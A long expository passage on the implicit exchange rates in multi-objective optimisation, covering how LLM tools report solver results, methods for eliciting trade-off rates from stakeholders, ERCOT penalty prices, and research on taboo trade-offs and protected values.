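The sensitivity questions matter most for a report on exchange rates, because their answers are shadow prices. Both models answered nearly all of them correctly with the ready-made function and none correctly with their own code. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to rough methods that the models devised in place of the standard calculation. They also found that when the language model chose the right function and inputs, its wording never misrepresented the function's output.

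This is good evidence for letting code compute the numbers and using the language model only to word them, but it has limits. Judging by the percentages, there were only 18 sensitivity questions. Both language models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well write the missing code correctly. o3 did slightly better without the functions on the questions about a given change, by what works out to two questions out of 39. Ready-made functions also can't cover every alternative that staff might ask about, and those questions had the lowest scores even with the stronger model.

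A computed number can still be described misleadingly. One of OptiChat's sample answers reports that profit is sensitive to customer orders, "with any unit decrease leading to an $86.3 loss". That "any" is unjustified unless someone has checked the range over which the shadow price holds. OptiChat does refuse to quote shadow prices for models with whole-number decisions, and offers instead to solve the model again with a specific change.

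Keeping the calculation separate from the writing seems worthwhile even if newer language models can do the arithmetic. A program that computes each rate, band and alternative the same way every time is easier to check than new code written for each question. For the workshop's report, the program could fill in the table and the three sentences from a template, without a language model. A language model becomes useful when readers ask follow-up questions or need the page in another language. The model should then receive the finished table, and a second program should confirm that every figure in the model's text appears in the table with the same unit.

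The program can't check the wording, so a person has to, especially where it uses "saves", "any" or "worth", each of which can turn a correct number into a false claim. If a worker asks why the solver didn't choose another plan and the language model writes a new constraint to answer, the person checking the wording should also read the constraint. Chen and colleagues reviewed such answers by hand because a wrong constraint occasionally produced the right total.

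Asking readers whether the text is clear won't catch these mistakes. Testers of an earlier version of OptiChat, described in *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023), praised its easy language, but a phrase can be easy to read and still contain one of these mistakes, as "$394,734 in cost savings" does. A better check is to give a few members of staff the page and ask what would happen to Saturday's stocktake if a point counted as $55.

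## Getting stakeholders to confirm or change the rates

The workshop's report gives people until Friday to object, but few can say whether $40 is the right figure for a satisfaction point. They can more easily say whether they would make a particular swap. The two changes at the ends of the report's band already provide such questions. Would you spend $300 to avoid a 5 a.m. start that would lower staff satisfaction by 10 points? Would you spend $400 to let two workers each keep a day off, which would prevent an 8-point loss?

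| Avoid the early start? | Move the stocktake? | What the answers imply |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A point is worth $30 to $50, so the plan stands |
| Yes | Yes | A point is worth at least $50 |
| No | No | A point is worth at most $30 |
| No | Yes | No single rate fits |

If the manager says yes to both, the analyst raises the rate above $50, solves again and asks about the nearest swaps in the new plan. Setting the rate to $55 means raising the satisfaction weight from 0.1 to 0.1375, and a late order then counts as about seven points instead of ten. The answers in the last row suggest that the survey penalises early starts too much or cancelled days off too little, and changing the weight won't fix that. Some people will answer that no amount would be enough, and the analyst shouldn't record that as a very high price.

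### Asking about one swap at a time

Haimes and Hall (1974) turned this kind of questioning into a procedure, the *surrogate worth trade-off method*, for planning water resources. The clinic's smooth cost curve shows how it works.

1. The analyst minimises cost with a cap on the other goal. With at most 14 unwanted night hours, the cheapest roster adds $200 to the wage bill, and the multiplier on the cap is $40 an hour.
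2. She shows the decision maker both totals and asks how attractive it would be to spend another $40 to remove one more hour. The answer is a score from −10 (strongly against) to +10 (strongly in favour), with 0 for indifference.
3. She tightens the cap after a positive score, loosens it after a negative one, and asks again.
4. She estimates where the score would be zero, solves the model there and checks the result with the decision maker.

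Suppose the manager answers +4 at 14 hours. The analyst tightens the cap to 9 hours, where the roster adds $450 and the next hour would cost $60, and the manager answers −4. A straight line between the two answers crosses zero at $50 an hour. The roster at that rate leaves 11.5 unwanted hours and adds $312.50. If the manager is indifferent there, $50 is her own rate at that point, which the formula alone could not supply.

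The scores have no unit, and the method uses only their sign and roughly where they reach zero. It also needs a multiplier, so in a model with whole-number decisions the analyst has to ask about the next available change instead, as in the workshop's two questions.

In an earlier method, by Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg (1972), the decision maker states the rate herself. They applied it to running an academic department. For the clinic's 14-hour roster, the analyst would ask the manager how much she would pay to remove one more unwanted hour. If she says $60 and the hour costs $40, removing more hours is an improvement. The analyst then shows her rosters with fewer and fewer unwanted hours, she picks the one she likes best, and the analyst repeats the process from that roster. Stating a figure unprompted is harder than reacting to one, but the manager can't be influenced by the analyst's $40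 if she hasn't seen it.

*Even swaps*, a method that Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa published in 1998, needs no objective function. The decision maker adjusts the plans on paper until they differ on only one goal. The workshop's current plan costs $6,000, loses 20 points and ships three orders late. Moving the stocktake would raise the cost to $6,400 and reduce the loss to 12 points. Three orders would still ship late, so the manager can ignore late orders. The analyst asks the manager for the most they would pay, on top of the $6,000, to reduce the current plan's loss from 20 points to 12.

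If the manager says $350, the current plan is as good to her as one that costs $6,350 and loses 12 points. The alternative costs $6,400 and loses the same 12 points, so the stocktake stays on Saturday. If she says $450, the alternative is better and the stocktake moves. Her $350 works out at about $44 a point, though only for these eight points. Because the method compares whole plans, it can also lead to a plan that the optimiser would not select under any weight.

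### Answers that shift with the question

All these methods assume that people have fairly steady preferences. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), a paper on a conversational tool for exploring trade-offs, cites Korhonen and Wallenius (1997), who found from experiments and practical experience that decision makers went back to options they had discarded, made mistakes, and learned what they wanted as they went along. They often stopped after a few rounds, perhaps because they were satisfied or tired, or because they gave losses more weight than gains. Their final plan could depend on where they had started.

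A nurse might give up $40 of pay to avoid an unwanted hour but want $55 to take one on. The analyst should ask both questions, start some people from a cheap roster and others from a generous one, and report any gap as a range. As the rate rises from $40 to $55, the number of unwanted hours in the clinic's roster falls from 14 to about 10. The nurse may find it easier to choose among these rosters than to settle on one rate.

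### Comparing a rate with outside figures

A figure from outside the model can show that a rate is implausible, though it rarely settles what the rate should be.

Contract penalties are the easiest to find. If the workshop's customers charge $150 for a late delivery, the other $250 of the $400 rate must represent something else, such as lost goodwill, and somebody should be able to say what. If they charge $600, the rate is too low, unless the cost term already includes the charge.

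Measured costs take more work. Suppose the workshop's records suggest that each lost point raises a worker's chance of quitting by 0.2 percentage points, and replacing a worker costs $8,000. Turnover then accounts for $16 of the $40. This figure covers the employer's loss but not the worker's. Like the Databricks estimate for reassigned customers, it is based on records rather than an experiment.

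Governments also publish values for things that have no market price. The UK Treasury's 2021 wellbeing guidance recommends valuing a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year, on a scale from 0 to 10, at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. Analysts adjust the figure for inflation and economic growth. The low end of the range comes from the value the government puts on health, and the high end from estimates of how income affects life satisfaction.

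£13,000 a year is £250 a week, several times the workshop's $40. But the two points measure different things, since a worker who takes a mark off for an hour of unplanned overtime hasn't become a whole point less satisfied with life. At $1.30 to the pound and in 2019 prices, the figures would agree if losing one shift point lowered life satisfaction by about an eighth of a point for a week. The workshop could check whether that is close by asking its staff both questions in one survey.

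The Treasury's figure is an average for judging public spending, so even a good conversion doesn't show what a particular worker would accept for losing a day off. It also gives a fall from 8 to 7 the same value as a fall from 4 to 3.

### Tools that hold the conversation

Several recent systems use a language model to question stakeholders. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tested one on a simplified version of San Francisco's school timetable. Ten schools with 5,857 students must each start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The district wants to limit both the average change from current start times and the number of students who start at once, which drives the cost of buses.

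Language models also played the stakeholders. Drossman and colleagues wrote 109 sets of preferences and combined each with two ways of speaking (vague or precise) and two kinds of feedback on proposed timetables, which made 436 simulated parents, principals and officials. Each talked to eight versions of the system, making 3,488 conversations. A conversation succeeded if it reached a timetable with the highest score that the stakeholder's preferences allowed.

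| Setting, for the best of four designs with GPT-4.1 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One exchange | 16.7% |
| One exchange, stakeholder told to share everything at once | 26.3% |
| Full conversation | 65.1% |

Conversation helped a lot, and the second row suggests that this wasn't only because stakeholders had held information back. An ordinary chatbot with no description of the problem and no special tools succeeded in 31.4% of full conversations with GPT-4.1 and 44.7% with the newer GPT-5.

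The stakeholders never saw an exchange rate. The best design could change the weights, and it was instructed to report the new timetable, the two district totals and any changes to the model. A parent might therefore hear that a weight had changed, but not what the change meant. The model counts the peak in hundreds of students and the disruption in average minutes, so with equal weights, 100 fewer students at the peak would offset one more minute of average change.

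In the published sample conversation, a parent asks for an earlier start at Ortega, a pre-kindergarten. After seeing several timetables, the parent accepts one that starts Ortega at 9:30, as the first proposal did. Its peak is 112 students lower than the first proposal's, and its average change is three minutes higher. Accepting it implies that avoiding one minute of average change is worth no more than lowering the peak by about 37 students. Knowing this figure would have made the choice easier to discuss with other parents.

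The study can't show whether such conversations recover a person's exchange rate, because the simulated stakeholders didn't have constant rates. Drossman and colleagues deliberately made them care about whether each district total stayed below a threshold, to represent people who think in acceptable levels. Real parents might also tire sooner or change their minds.

People who see only plans may also miss errors in the optimisation model. In a design that let the language model write its own code, the system suggested leaving some schools without a start time. The simulated principal agreed to continue, and the code then exempted one school from the rule that every school must have a start time.

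ParetoChat, which Ceyhan built at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, shows the user its weights. The user asks for a plan in ordinary language, and a language model translates the request into weights, priorities, targets or limits. The solver returns one plan, and the tool reports the plan's results and how it interpreted the request.

In Ceyhan's example, a user asks a tool to balance delivery cost and delivery time equally. The tool reports that it weighted each goal at 50% and proposes a plan that costs €9,000 with an average delivery time of 36 minutes. The solver had first scaled each goal by its range across the available plans, €96,000 for cost and 20 minutes for time, so equal weights made one minute of average delivery time worth €4,800. The next plan, at €14,000 and 35 minutes, scored slightly worse because saving that minute would have cost €5,000.

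Two of the plans that set those ranges were worse than another plan on one goal and no better on the other. Without them, a minute would have been worth exactly €5,000 and the two plans being compared would have tied. The user saw "50%" and could not have worked this out. Neither could the language model, because the tool doesn't give it the scales of the goals. To report the rate, the solver would have to return the ranges with the plan.

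The user then asked for about 30 minutes, received a plan at €25,000 and 34 minutes, objected to the cost, and got the €14,000 plan as a compromise. If the user adopts it, an analyst can infer that saving a minute is worth at least €5,000 to them (the cost of going from 36 minutes to 35) and at most €11,000 (the cost of going from 35 to 34).

The translation can also go wrong. On a past dispatch problem with 449 orders and 284 couriers, a user asked ParetoChat to minimise delivery delay and then asked twice to reduce it further. Each time the tool used a weighted sum. Weights of 0.8 on delivery delay and 0.1 on travel to the pickup gave 288 minutes of delay and 633 of travel. If the solver added the minutes unscaled, a minute of delay counted as eight minutes of travel. Removing three more minutes of delay would have added 35 minutes of travel, about twelve per minute of delay removed, so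 the solver did not make that trade. It did once the weights were 0.9 and 0.05, which raised the rate to eighteen. The tool switched to a strict ranking only when the user asked for one by name.

In simulations, artificial decision makers looked at an average of five to seven plans with ParetoChat, compared with roughly nine to twenty-five with two established interactive methods, but the results were less reliable. On problems with three goals and a constant exchange rate, ParetoChat found the best plan in 1 of 30 runs, and in 9 of 30 when Ceyhan made the artificial decision maker continue for at least 15 rounds.

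*VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) goes furthest in hiding the weight, and presents this as a benefit because stakeholders needn't specify one. Its simulated health programme can contact up to 400 of 800 mothers in each round. When a planner asks to favour a group of mothers, a language model writes small bonuses for contacting them, and a solver adds these to the programme's original objective. After each round, the language model uses a comparison of the results to revise the bonuses. The planner can judge the balance between total benefit and coverage and ask for a different one, but never sees a rate.

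An exchange rate still exists. Xiong and Tambe prove that the method settles on a plan on the Pareto frontier if the language model's bonuses correspond to "some implicit scalarization weight". In one printed log, the bonus is 0.02 for an older mother and −0.01 for a younger one, so contacting an older mother in place of a younger one makes up for a loss of up to 0.03 in the original objective. The older mothers' share of contacts rose from 47.6% to 53.3%, while the programme's total benefit fell by 63, to 8,511. The same bonuses gave a total a further 14 lower in the next round, so chance may explain part of the first drop.

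The wording of a request gives little idea of how far the plan will move. The experiments used requests such as to "slightly prefer" mothers with low incomes. Those mothers received 22% of the contacts under the original objective and 75% when the objective favoured them. A planner who meant "slightly" would probably object, but only if somebody showed her the two percentages.

### Formal approval of penalty prices

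Electricity markets need a formal procedure for approving these numbers, because a penalty can set the price that everyone pays. *Setting the Shadow Price Caps and Power Balance Penalties in SCED* (Stephenson, 2014) describes the written procedure Texas used that year. An advisory committee reviewed the method for capping shadow prices, and the board of ERCOT, the grid operator, had to approve both the method and the values. A subcommittee recommended new penalties on 5 March because the highest permitted offer was about to rise. The committee endorsed them unanimously on 27 March, and they went to the board on 8 April. ERCOT's rules of October 2024 instead require the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, to approve the method and the values.

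The same rules explain each cap by the swaps it allows. If moving a megawatt of output from one generator to another takes only 0.02 megawatts off an overloaded line, a cap of $2,800 allows the move when the second generator costs up to $56 more per megawatt-hour. The highest cap, $5,251, allows a difference of about $105.

ERCOT also shows what a much higher cap would do. To bring in a $5,000 generator in the same situation, the cap would have to be $250,000, which could add $125,000 per megawatt-hour to the price at some locations. A regulator can judge the cap from this example without reading the code. A clinic could similarly describe its weight by listing which agency shifts it buys at $40 an hour and which it would buy at $60.

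The rules also fix in advance when a cap must change. For example, if the solver fails to keep a line within its limit for more than 20 hours in any 30 days, ERCOT recalculates that line's cap by a set formula.

In 2008, traders asked California's grid operator to justify a penalty of $5,000. The operator's tariff, a rulebook that the federal energy regulator must approve, later set the penalty for relaxing a transmission limit at $5,000 per megawatt-hour in the day-ahead market and $1,500 in the real-time market. Putting the number in a tariff makes it public and stops the operator from changing it alone, but does not by itself provide the justification the traders wanted.

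### Disagreement, and people nobody asked

Before anyone negotiates a rate, the analyst should check whether the disagreement affects the plan. If one worker at the workshop thinks a point is worth $35 and another thinks $45, both rates produce the same shifts. But at the clinic, the manager's $20 and the nurses' $60 produce rosters that differ by ten unwanted hours.

Averaging the two gives $40, but it gives each side a reason to exaggerate. If the nurses claim $100 while the manager still says $20, the average is $60, the rate the nurses wanted. The median of many answers is harder to manipulate, but it may not reflect the views of the people most affected. Suppose 20 nurses who rarely work nights would trade at $10 an hour and five who often do would trade at $60. The median is $10, and the roster it produces leaves 21.5 unwanted hours, nearly all of them for the five. It seems better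 to show everyone the rosters that the competing rates produce, with the hours listed for each nurse, and to have a named person decide and give a reason.

The conversational tools offer little help with group decisions. Ceyhan notes that ParetoChat cannot support them. In the San Francisco experiment, which dealt with one stakeholder at a time, each simulated parent could reach a favourite timetable, but a district can adopt only one.

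Some people have no part in the discussion, such as the clinic's patients, the agency nurses, or the customers whose orders arrive late. Leaving people out can also make a plan fail. According to Drossman and colleagues, an earlier attempt to optimise school start times in Boston failed because stakeholders felt excluded, and the researchers who later worked with San Francisco built interactive tools in response.

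Inviting people to take part may still favour those who speak in numbers. In the San Francisco simulations, precise speakers reached their best timetable in 73.4% of conversations and vague speakers in 56.9%, although both groups had the same preferences. An analyst who asks for views on a rate should therefore also present the question as a choice between two rosters, and help people who answer "mornings are hard for us" to say which roster they prefer.

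### Recording a changed weight

The Texas document that Stephenson sent to the board begins with a log of the date, version, description and author of every revision since 2010. The entry for May 2013 records an increase in the highest permitted offer from $4,500 to $5,000, and lists when the subcommittee, the committee and the board each acted. Other entries are less useful. One from July 2013 lists the company behind the change and the committee's request for an impact analysis, but not what changed or why.

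For the clinic, a useful record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Old rate | $40 an hour, chosen by a language model |
| New rate | $50 an hour |
| Reason | The manager favoured removing another hour at $40 and opposed it at $60 |
| Effect this week | Unwanted hours fall from 14 to 11.5, and the wage bill rises by $112.50 |
| Decided by | The clinic's manager, 14 October |
| Objections | Two night nurses asked for $60 |
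| Not consulted | Patients, agency nurses |
| Next review | When agency prices change, or after eight weeks |

The record should distinguish approval from silence. If nobody replies to the workshop's report by Friday, the entry should read "no objections received", because the staff may not have seen the page.

The new rate also has to go where the model gets its numbers. If the clinic's manager reuses her original request next month, the language model will write new code and may choose $40 again, or $20. So the confirmed $50 should be in the request itself or in the data file that the program reads, with a test that stops the run if the weight in the finished model doesn't match the record.

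## When people refuse to put a price on something

A night nurse who reads that the clinic now counts an unwanted hour as $50 might object that the figure is too low, or that nobody should measure her nights in dollars at all. Raising the rate doesn't answer the second objection, which is even more likely when the goal is safety or dignity.

### Anger at the question

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues call an exchange of money for something people hold sacred a *taboo trade-off*. For their first experiment, they recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups and selected 90 with consistent libertarian, conservative, liberal or socialist views. The students judged five routine deals, such as paying a house cleaner, and nine taboo ones, such as buying votes, transplant organs or the right to adopt an orphan. An outrage score from 1 to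 7 combined anger, harsh opinions of anyone who would allow the deal, and a wish to avoid or punish such people. It averaged 2.68 for the routine deals and 4.48 for the taboo ones.

Libertarians hardly minded the taboo deals, socialists disliked even the routine ones, and liberals objected more than conservatives to paying for doctors and lawyers. An analyst therefore can't rely on her own reaction to predict which rates will offend other people.

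In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director who could pay for a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny. In one version, the operation would use up $1 million that the hospital could spend on equipment and salaries. In the other, there was only one liver, and another sick boy needed it too. The story also varied whom or what Robert chose and how long he took. The table gives the average outrage at his decision:

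| | Johnny or $1 million | Johnny or another boy |
|---|---|---|
| Robert saved Johnny | 2.45 | 3.72 |
| Robert chose the alternative | 5.41 | 3.81 |
| Robert decided quickly | 3.23 | 4.37 |
| Robert decided after long thought | 4.48 | 3.18 |

Readers thought better of Robert for thinking at length when he was choosing between two children, but worse of him when he was choosing between a child and money. When money was at stake, hesitating counted against him even if he made the choice readers wanted and saved Johnny. Outrage averaged 1.51 when he saved Johnny at once and 3.43 when he did so only after long thought.

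Readers of a report that prices injuries may react in the same way. Learning that somebody weighed their safety against the budget may upset them even if the rate is generous. But the participants were judging a stranger in a short story, so the study can't show how staff would react to a figure that a language model had put in their employer's software.

Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, report that people find it offensive as well as difficult to be asked what their children or friendships are worth in money. In their theory, a trade becomes taboo when someone applies market pricing to a relationship based on sharing, authority or equal turns. Overtime already has a wage, so a rate of $40 an hour should offend few people. Christmas shifts may be different if the nurses have always taken them in turns. The report could then express the trade in turns instead of dollars, as in "this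 roster gives Ana her second Christmas shift in a row".

According to Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003), people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as a routine one or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. An analyst can do this honestly or dishonestly. If the clinic has promised to use the money it saves on agency nurses to pay for a second emergency room nurse, the trade is between tired nurses and patients at risk, and the report should describe it that way. If the savings go to the owner, the same description is a lie, and readers may well believe it. The report should therefore mention another use for the money only if the person who controls the budget has committed to it.

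### How firm a refusal is

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, studied values that people refuse to trade for other things, especially money. In five studies, they asked people questions about various values, or how much they would pay to prevent a harmful action. When people refused to trade a value, they also tended to say that the amount of damage made no difference, to care about their own part in the harm, and to feel a moral duty. The idea of a trade made them angry, and they tended to deny that one was needed.

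To test whether people give such answers just to show commitment, Baron and Spranca had some participants answer without telling the researchers which value they had in mind, and the pattern remained. Lim and Baron found the same properties among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States.

Baron and Spranca think protected values come from rules about actions rather than from a judgement of outcomes. One of their questions was about buying the last available share in a company that does something harmful. Another buyer will take the share if you don't, and the purchase won't affect the price. Someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to refuse the share, but someone who follows the rule "take no part in this" does.

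In an objective function, a protected value would have an infinite exchange rate. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested whether people really hold such absolute values. They read 13 actions to 50 students and asked whether each could ever be acceptable if the benefits were large enough. 80% said that exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals could never be acceptable, and the average "never" response across all 13 actions was 57%.

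The students then tried to think of benefits that would justify the actions they had ruled out. They found some for about half of their refusals but withdrew only about a tenth of the refusals. In a second experiment with 50 people, participants could tick the conditions under which an action would be acceptable. They ticked saving a human life in 30% of cases and economic benefits in 11%. Later experiments found that people expressed protected values less often when the harm was small or unlikely.

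Other researchers doubt some of these properties. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin reproduced the indifference to quantity with one method of measuring preferences but not with another. Tanner and Medin (2004), in a paper also called *Protected Values*, found that describing outcomes positively or negatively affected the choices of people with few protected values but not of those with strong ones. A refusal to name a price may therefore be less sensitive to wording than an answer such as "$40".

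The analyst should record a refusal as an answer and ask what it covers, such as whether the nurse would also refuse a tiny risk of a minor injury, or would refuse if the gain were another person's safety instead of money. If she accepts either, the rule has limits that the model can include. If she still refuses, the report should count her among the refusals and leave her out of any average because, as Baron and Leshner point out, a single infinite value makes the average infinite. Many of these refusals will be about an action, such as leaving a nurse alone with a violent patient, and a hard constraint expresses such a rule better than any weight.

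### Goods that may not fit on one scale

A more philosophical objection is that some goods have no exchange rate. Joseph Raz argued that refusing to compare certain things is part of valuing them. Tetlock and colleagues summarise this idea, *constitutive incommensurability*, as "To compare is to destroy". Someone who would sell a friendship for enough money isn't a good friend, even if nobody ever offers that much. By the same reasoning, an employer who would let a supervisor humiliate a worker for money doesn't respect her, whether the price is $1 million or $2 million.

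An analyst who reports such a rate is describing a comparison that was already in the code. If people find the comparison degrading, the manager can replace the penalty term with a ban on the treatment, but only if somebody tells her that the term exists.

Raz also argued that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose a nurse is choosing between a job with every weekend free and one that pays $6,000 a year more, and she thinks neither is better. If the two were equally good, adding $100 to the second salary would make that job better. She doesn't think it would, so the jobs weren't equally good to begin with.

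Ruth Chang, another philosopher, accepts that such options are not equal but argues that they are still comparable. If the second job paid only $1 more, the nurse would clearly prefer free weekends, so the two jobs would be comparable. Chang finds it implausible that raising the salary by one more dollar could ever make comparable jobs incomparable, and concludes that they are comparable even at $6,000 more. She calls such options *on a par*. Critics answer that step-by-step arguments are unreliable when there is no sharp boundary, and that it may be vague which job is better.

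A common reply to both philosophers is that any optimiser that picks a plan has acted as if some rate held. This is true of a weighted sum, because the formula contains an exact rate whatever the nurse believes. But that rate is little evidence of her values. If she takes the free weekends, her choice shows only that they count for at least $6,000 in that decision. If she had just as happily taken the money, it would have shown that they count for at most $6,000. Neither bound measures a preference she holds. The reply therefore supports the statement "this roster counts an hour as $50" but not "an hour is worth $50 to the nurses".

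A better argument for using a steady rate is that an inconsistent one can waste money. Suppose the clinic pays $90 in May to spare a nurse one unwanted hour, then refuses to pay $30 in June to spare her another. If it had made the opposite choice both times, she would have worked the same number of unwanted hours and the clinic would have saved $60. Even someone who thinks hours and dollars can't be ranked against each other can accept this, because only the dollars differ. The argument assumes that the two hours are alike. If the May hour was on her daughter's birthday, the clinic may have had a good reason to pay more.

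When people consider two plans on a par, the optimiser's precision is misleading. The workshop's solver leaves the stocktake on Saturday when a point is priced at $49.99 and moves it when a point is priced at $50.01, although nobody values a day off that precisely. The analyst can have the solver produce both plans, then ask a person to choose.

### Agreements that depend on vagueness

The manager and the nurses may have agreed to "spare the nurses where possible" only because each side read it differently. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, warn that having to make objectives explicit may expose previously hidden policy trade-offs. Coyle develops the point in a commentary for the Brookings Institution, *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. People who disagree about whether prison is for retribution or rehabilitation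 can still agree on sentencing guidelines. A government can set up an emergency loan scheme without deciding whether it mainly wants to save jobs or get the money back. If an algorithm awards the loans, someone has to decide which of those aims matters more, because the algorithm needs an objective.

Coyle's main example is the British exam results of 2020. The pandemic had stopped the exams, so an algorithm adjusted the grades teachers had predicted. It gave most weight to matching each school's results from previous years, which penalised the best pupils at schools that usually did badly. Small classes were exempt, which helped private schools. After a few days of protest, the government withdrew the results and used the teachers' grades. The aim had been to prevent grade inflation, but the government hadn't said so in advance. Coyle thinks statisticians might have warned of the consequences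 if it had.

That example seems to support disclosure more strongly than Coyle does. The vagueness ended when somebody set the weights, and secrecy only delayed the argument until the pupils already had their grades. She also reports that some scholars see a benefit in explicit aims. By one model's estimate, the US prison population could be 40% smaller, with no more reoffending, if an algorithm made bail decisions. The algorithm might refuse bail to a larger share of minority defendants, but officials could require equal shares across groups and, those scholars argue, still do better than judges.

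Coyle expects openness about aims to be uncomfortable, and she calls it naïve to think openness will resolve conflicts where people don't trust the police or the courts. She would first make those institutions trustworthy again. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, adds that transparency can leave citizens dependent on experts. At the clinic, publishing the $50 figure gives the nurses little power if only the manager can change it.

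Disclosing the rate can also start an argument whose outcome affects nobody. Workers who would name $35 and $45 a point would get the same shifts, so they don't need to agree on a rate. The report can therefore lead with the plan and the range of rates that produce it, $30 to $50, and leave the exact $40 in the table. If next week's orders narrow the range to between $42 and $50, the two sides will have to discuss the rate, but they will at least have a specific decision to make.

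Before asking people to settle a conflict, the analyst should also check that it is unavoidable. Fazelpour (*Disciplining Deliberation*, 2024) questions the habit of treating a formal trade-off in machine learning as a direct conflict between social values. The clinic's trade-off between wages and nights holds only for the current staff and shift times. Even if a ten-hour shift suited both the nurses and the budget, the solver could not select it unless someone had included it as an option.

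### Exploiting a published rate

The workshop counts a late order as $400 and pays a courier $250 to prevent one. If the courier saw the $400 figure on the noticeboard and knew that nobody else could deliver on time, he or she could ask for $399. Staff could also take advantage of the rate for their own points, which is $40 each. Moving the stocktake costs $400 and saves two workers four points each, which count as $320. If each worker withheld six points instead of four, the total would count as $480 and the solver would move the stocktake.

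Hiding the $40 wouldn't stop the staff from exaggerating, since they could still withhold every mark. Calculating the points from recorded events, such as cancelled days off, would be better. The late-order rate is different because it is effectively the most the workshop would pay for a courier. The manager can show it to staff and auditors but keep it from suppliers until they have quoted.

Traders have exploited the rules of real optimisers. In 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million to settle a case with the US federal energy regulator. The regulator said that a subsidiary of the bank had designed bids that made grid operators in California and the Midwest pay it premium rates outside the normal market. The bank neither admitted nor denied the violations. The bids exploited payment rules rather than a published exchange rate, so the case shows that people will study an optimiser for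 profit, but it doesn't show that publishing a rate caused the harm.

A published figure can also change behaviour when nobody is trying to game it. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have taken the fine as the price of extra childcare. Similarly, a supervisor who learns that an hour over the limit counts as $11 may start to treat that hour as something she can buy, even though the limit came from an agreement with the staff.

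Reporting a single figure can also hide disagreement. Suppose the workshop's staff were asked how much a satisfaction point is worth and gave answers from $25 to $70, with a median of $40. At $25 the solver would bring in the 5 a.m. start on Monday, and at $70 it would move the stocktake. Reporting only the median would wrongly suggest that the plan is settled, so the report should give the range of answers and the plan at each end.

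### Choosing a limit, a priority or a menu

People who reject a price can choose another form for the objective, but each form has costs of its own. Take a fictional warehouse where forklifts cross a walkway that staff use. It has three possible plans:

| Plan | Weekly cost | Minutes of forklifts in the walkway |
|---|---|---|
| Present routes | $5,000 | 120 |
| One-way routes | $6,000 | 20 |
| Deliveries at night | $26,000 | 19 |

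If the staff insist that safety comes first, the manager may use a lexicographic objective that minimises forklift minutes first and cost second. The solver picks night deliveries, which cost $20,000 more than one-way routes and remove a single minute. It would still pick them if they cost $26 million or removed only one second.

Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that the infinite value behind such a ranking is coherent. The $20,000 could probably prevent more injuries elsewhere in the building, but a model that counts only forklifts leaves those injuries out. Adding privacy as a second protected value, ranked below safety, makes things worse, because the solver will accept cameras in the changing rooms to remove one more forklift minute.

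A hard limit of 30 minutes leads to the one-way routes and avoids that waste, but it allows 30 minutes and rules out 31. It also gives no credit for going below the limit. If another plan had only 5 minutes of forklifts and cost $6,001, the solver would reject it because it costs a dollar more. A badly chosen limit can be as expensive as a strict priority, since a limit of 19 minutes would again force night deliveries, and one of 18 would leave no feasible plan. The limit still has a shadow price, which the report should describe as the cost of the rule, not the value of anyone's safety.

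The manager can combine the two forms by minimising the minutes above 30 first and cost second. Both of the safer plans then score zero on the first goal, so the solver picks the cheaper one. If a blocked aisle makes 30 minutes impossible one week, the solver still returns the plan with the smallest excess.

She could also show the staff all three plans and let them choose. They would probably reject night deliveries at once, and nobody would have to say what a minute is worth. This works for a floor layout that changes once a year, but not for a program that makes hundreds of small decisions a week. The method also gives power to whoever draws up the list, because the staff can't choose a plan they never see.

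A price remains the most practical choice for small, frequent trades, and people may not have to agree closely on what it is. In the warehouse, any price between $10 and $20,000 a minute leads to one-way routes. A hard limit suits a harm that nobody should suffer whatever others gain, such as working under an unsecured load. Strict priority is safe only if every available improvement on the top goal is large enough to matter, so each time the solver runs, the analyst should check how much the lower goals lost for the last improvement.

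If the warehouse adopts the 30-minute limit, it can report the decision without putting a price on anyone's safety: "Forklifts may use the walkway for at most 30 minutes a week. Under this plan they use it for 20. The plan does not remove another minute, which would cost $20,000 a week."
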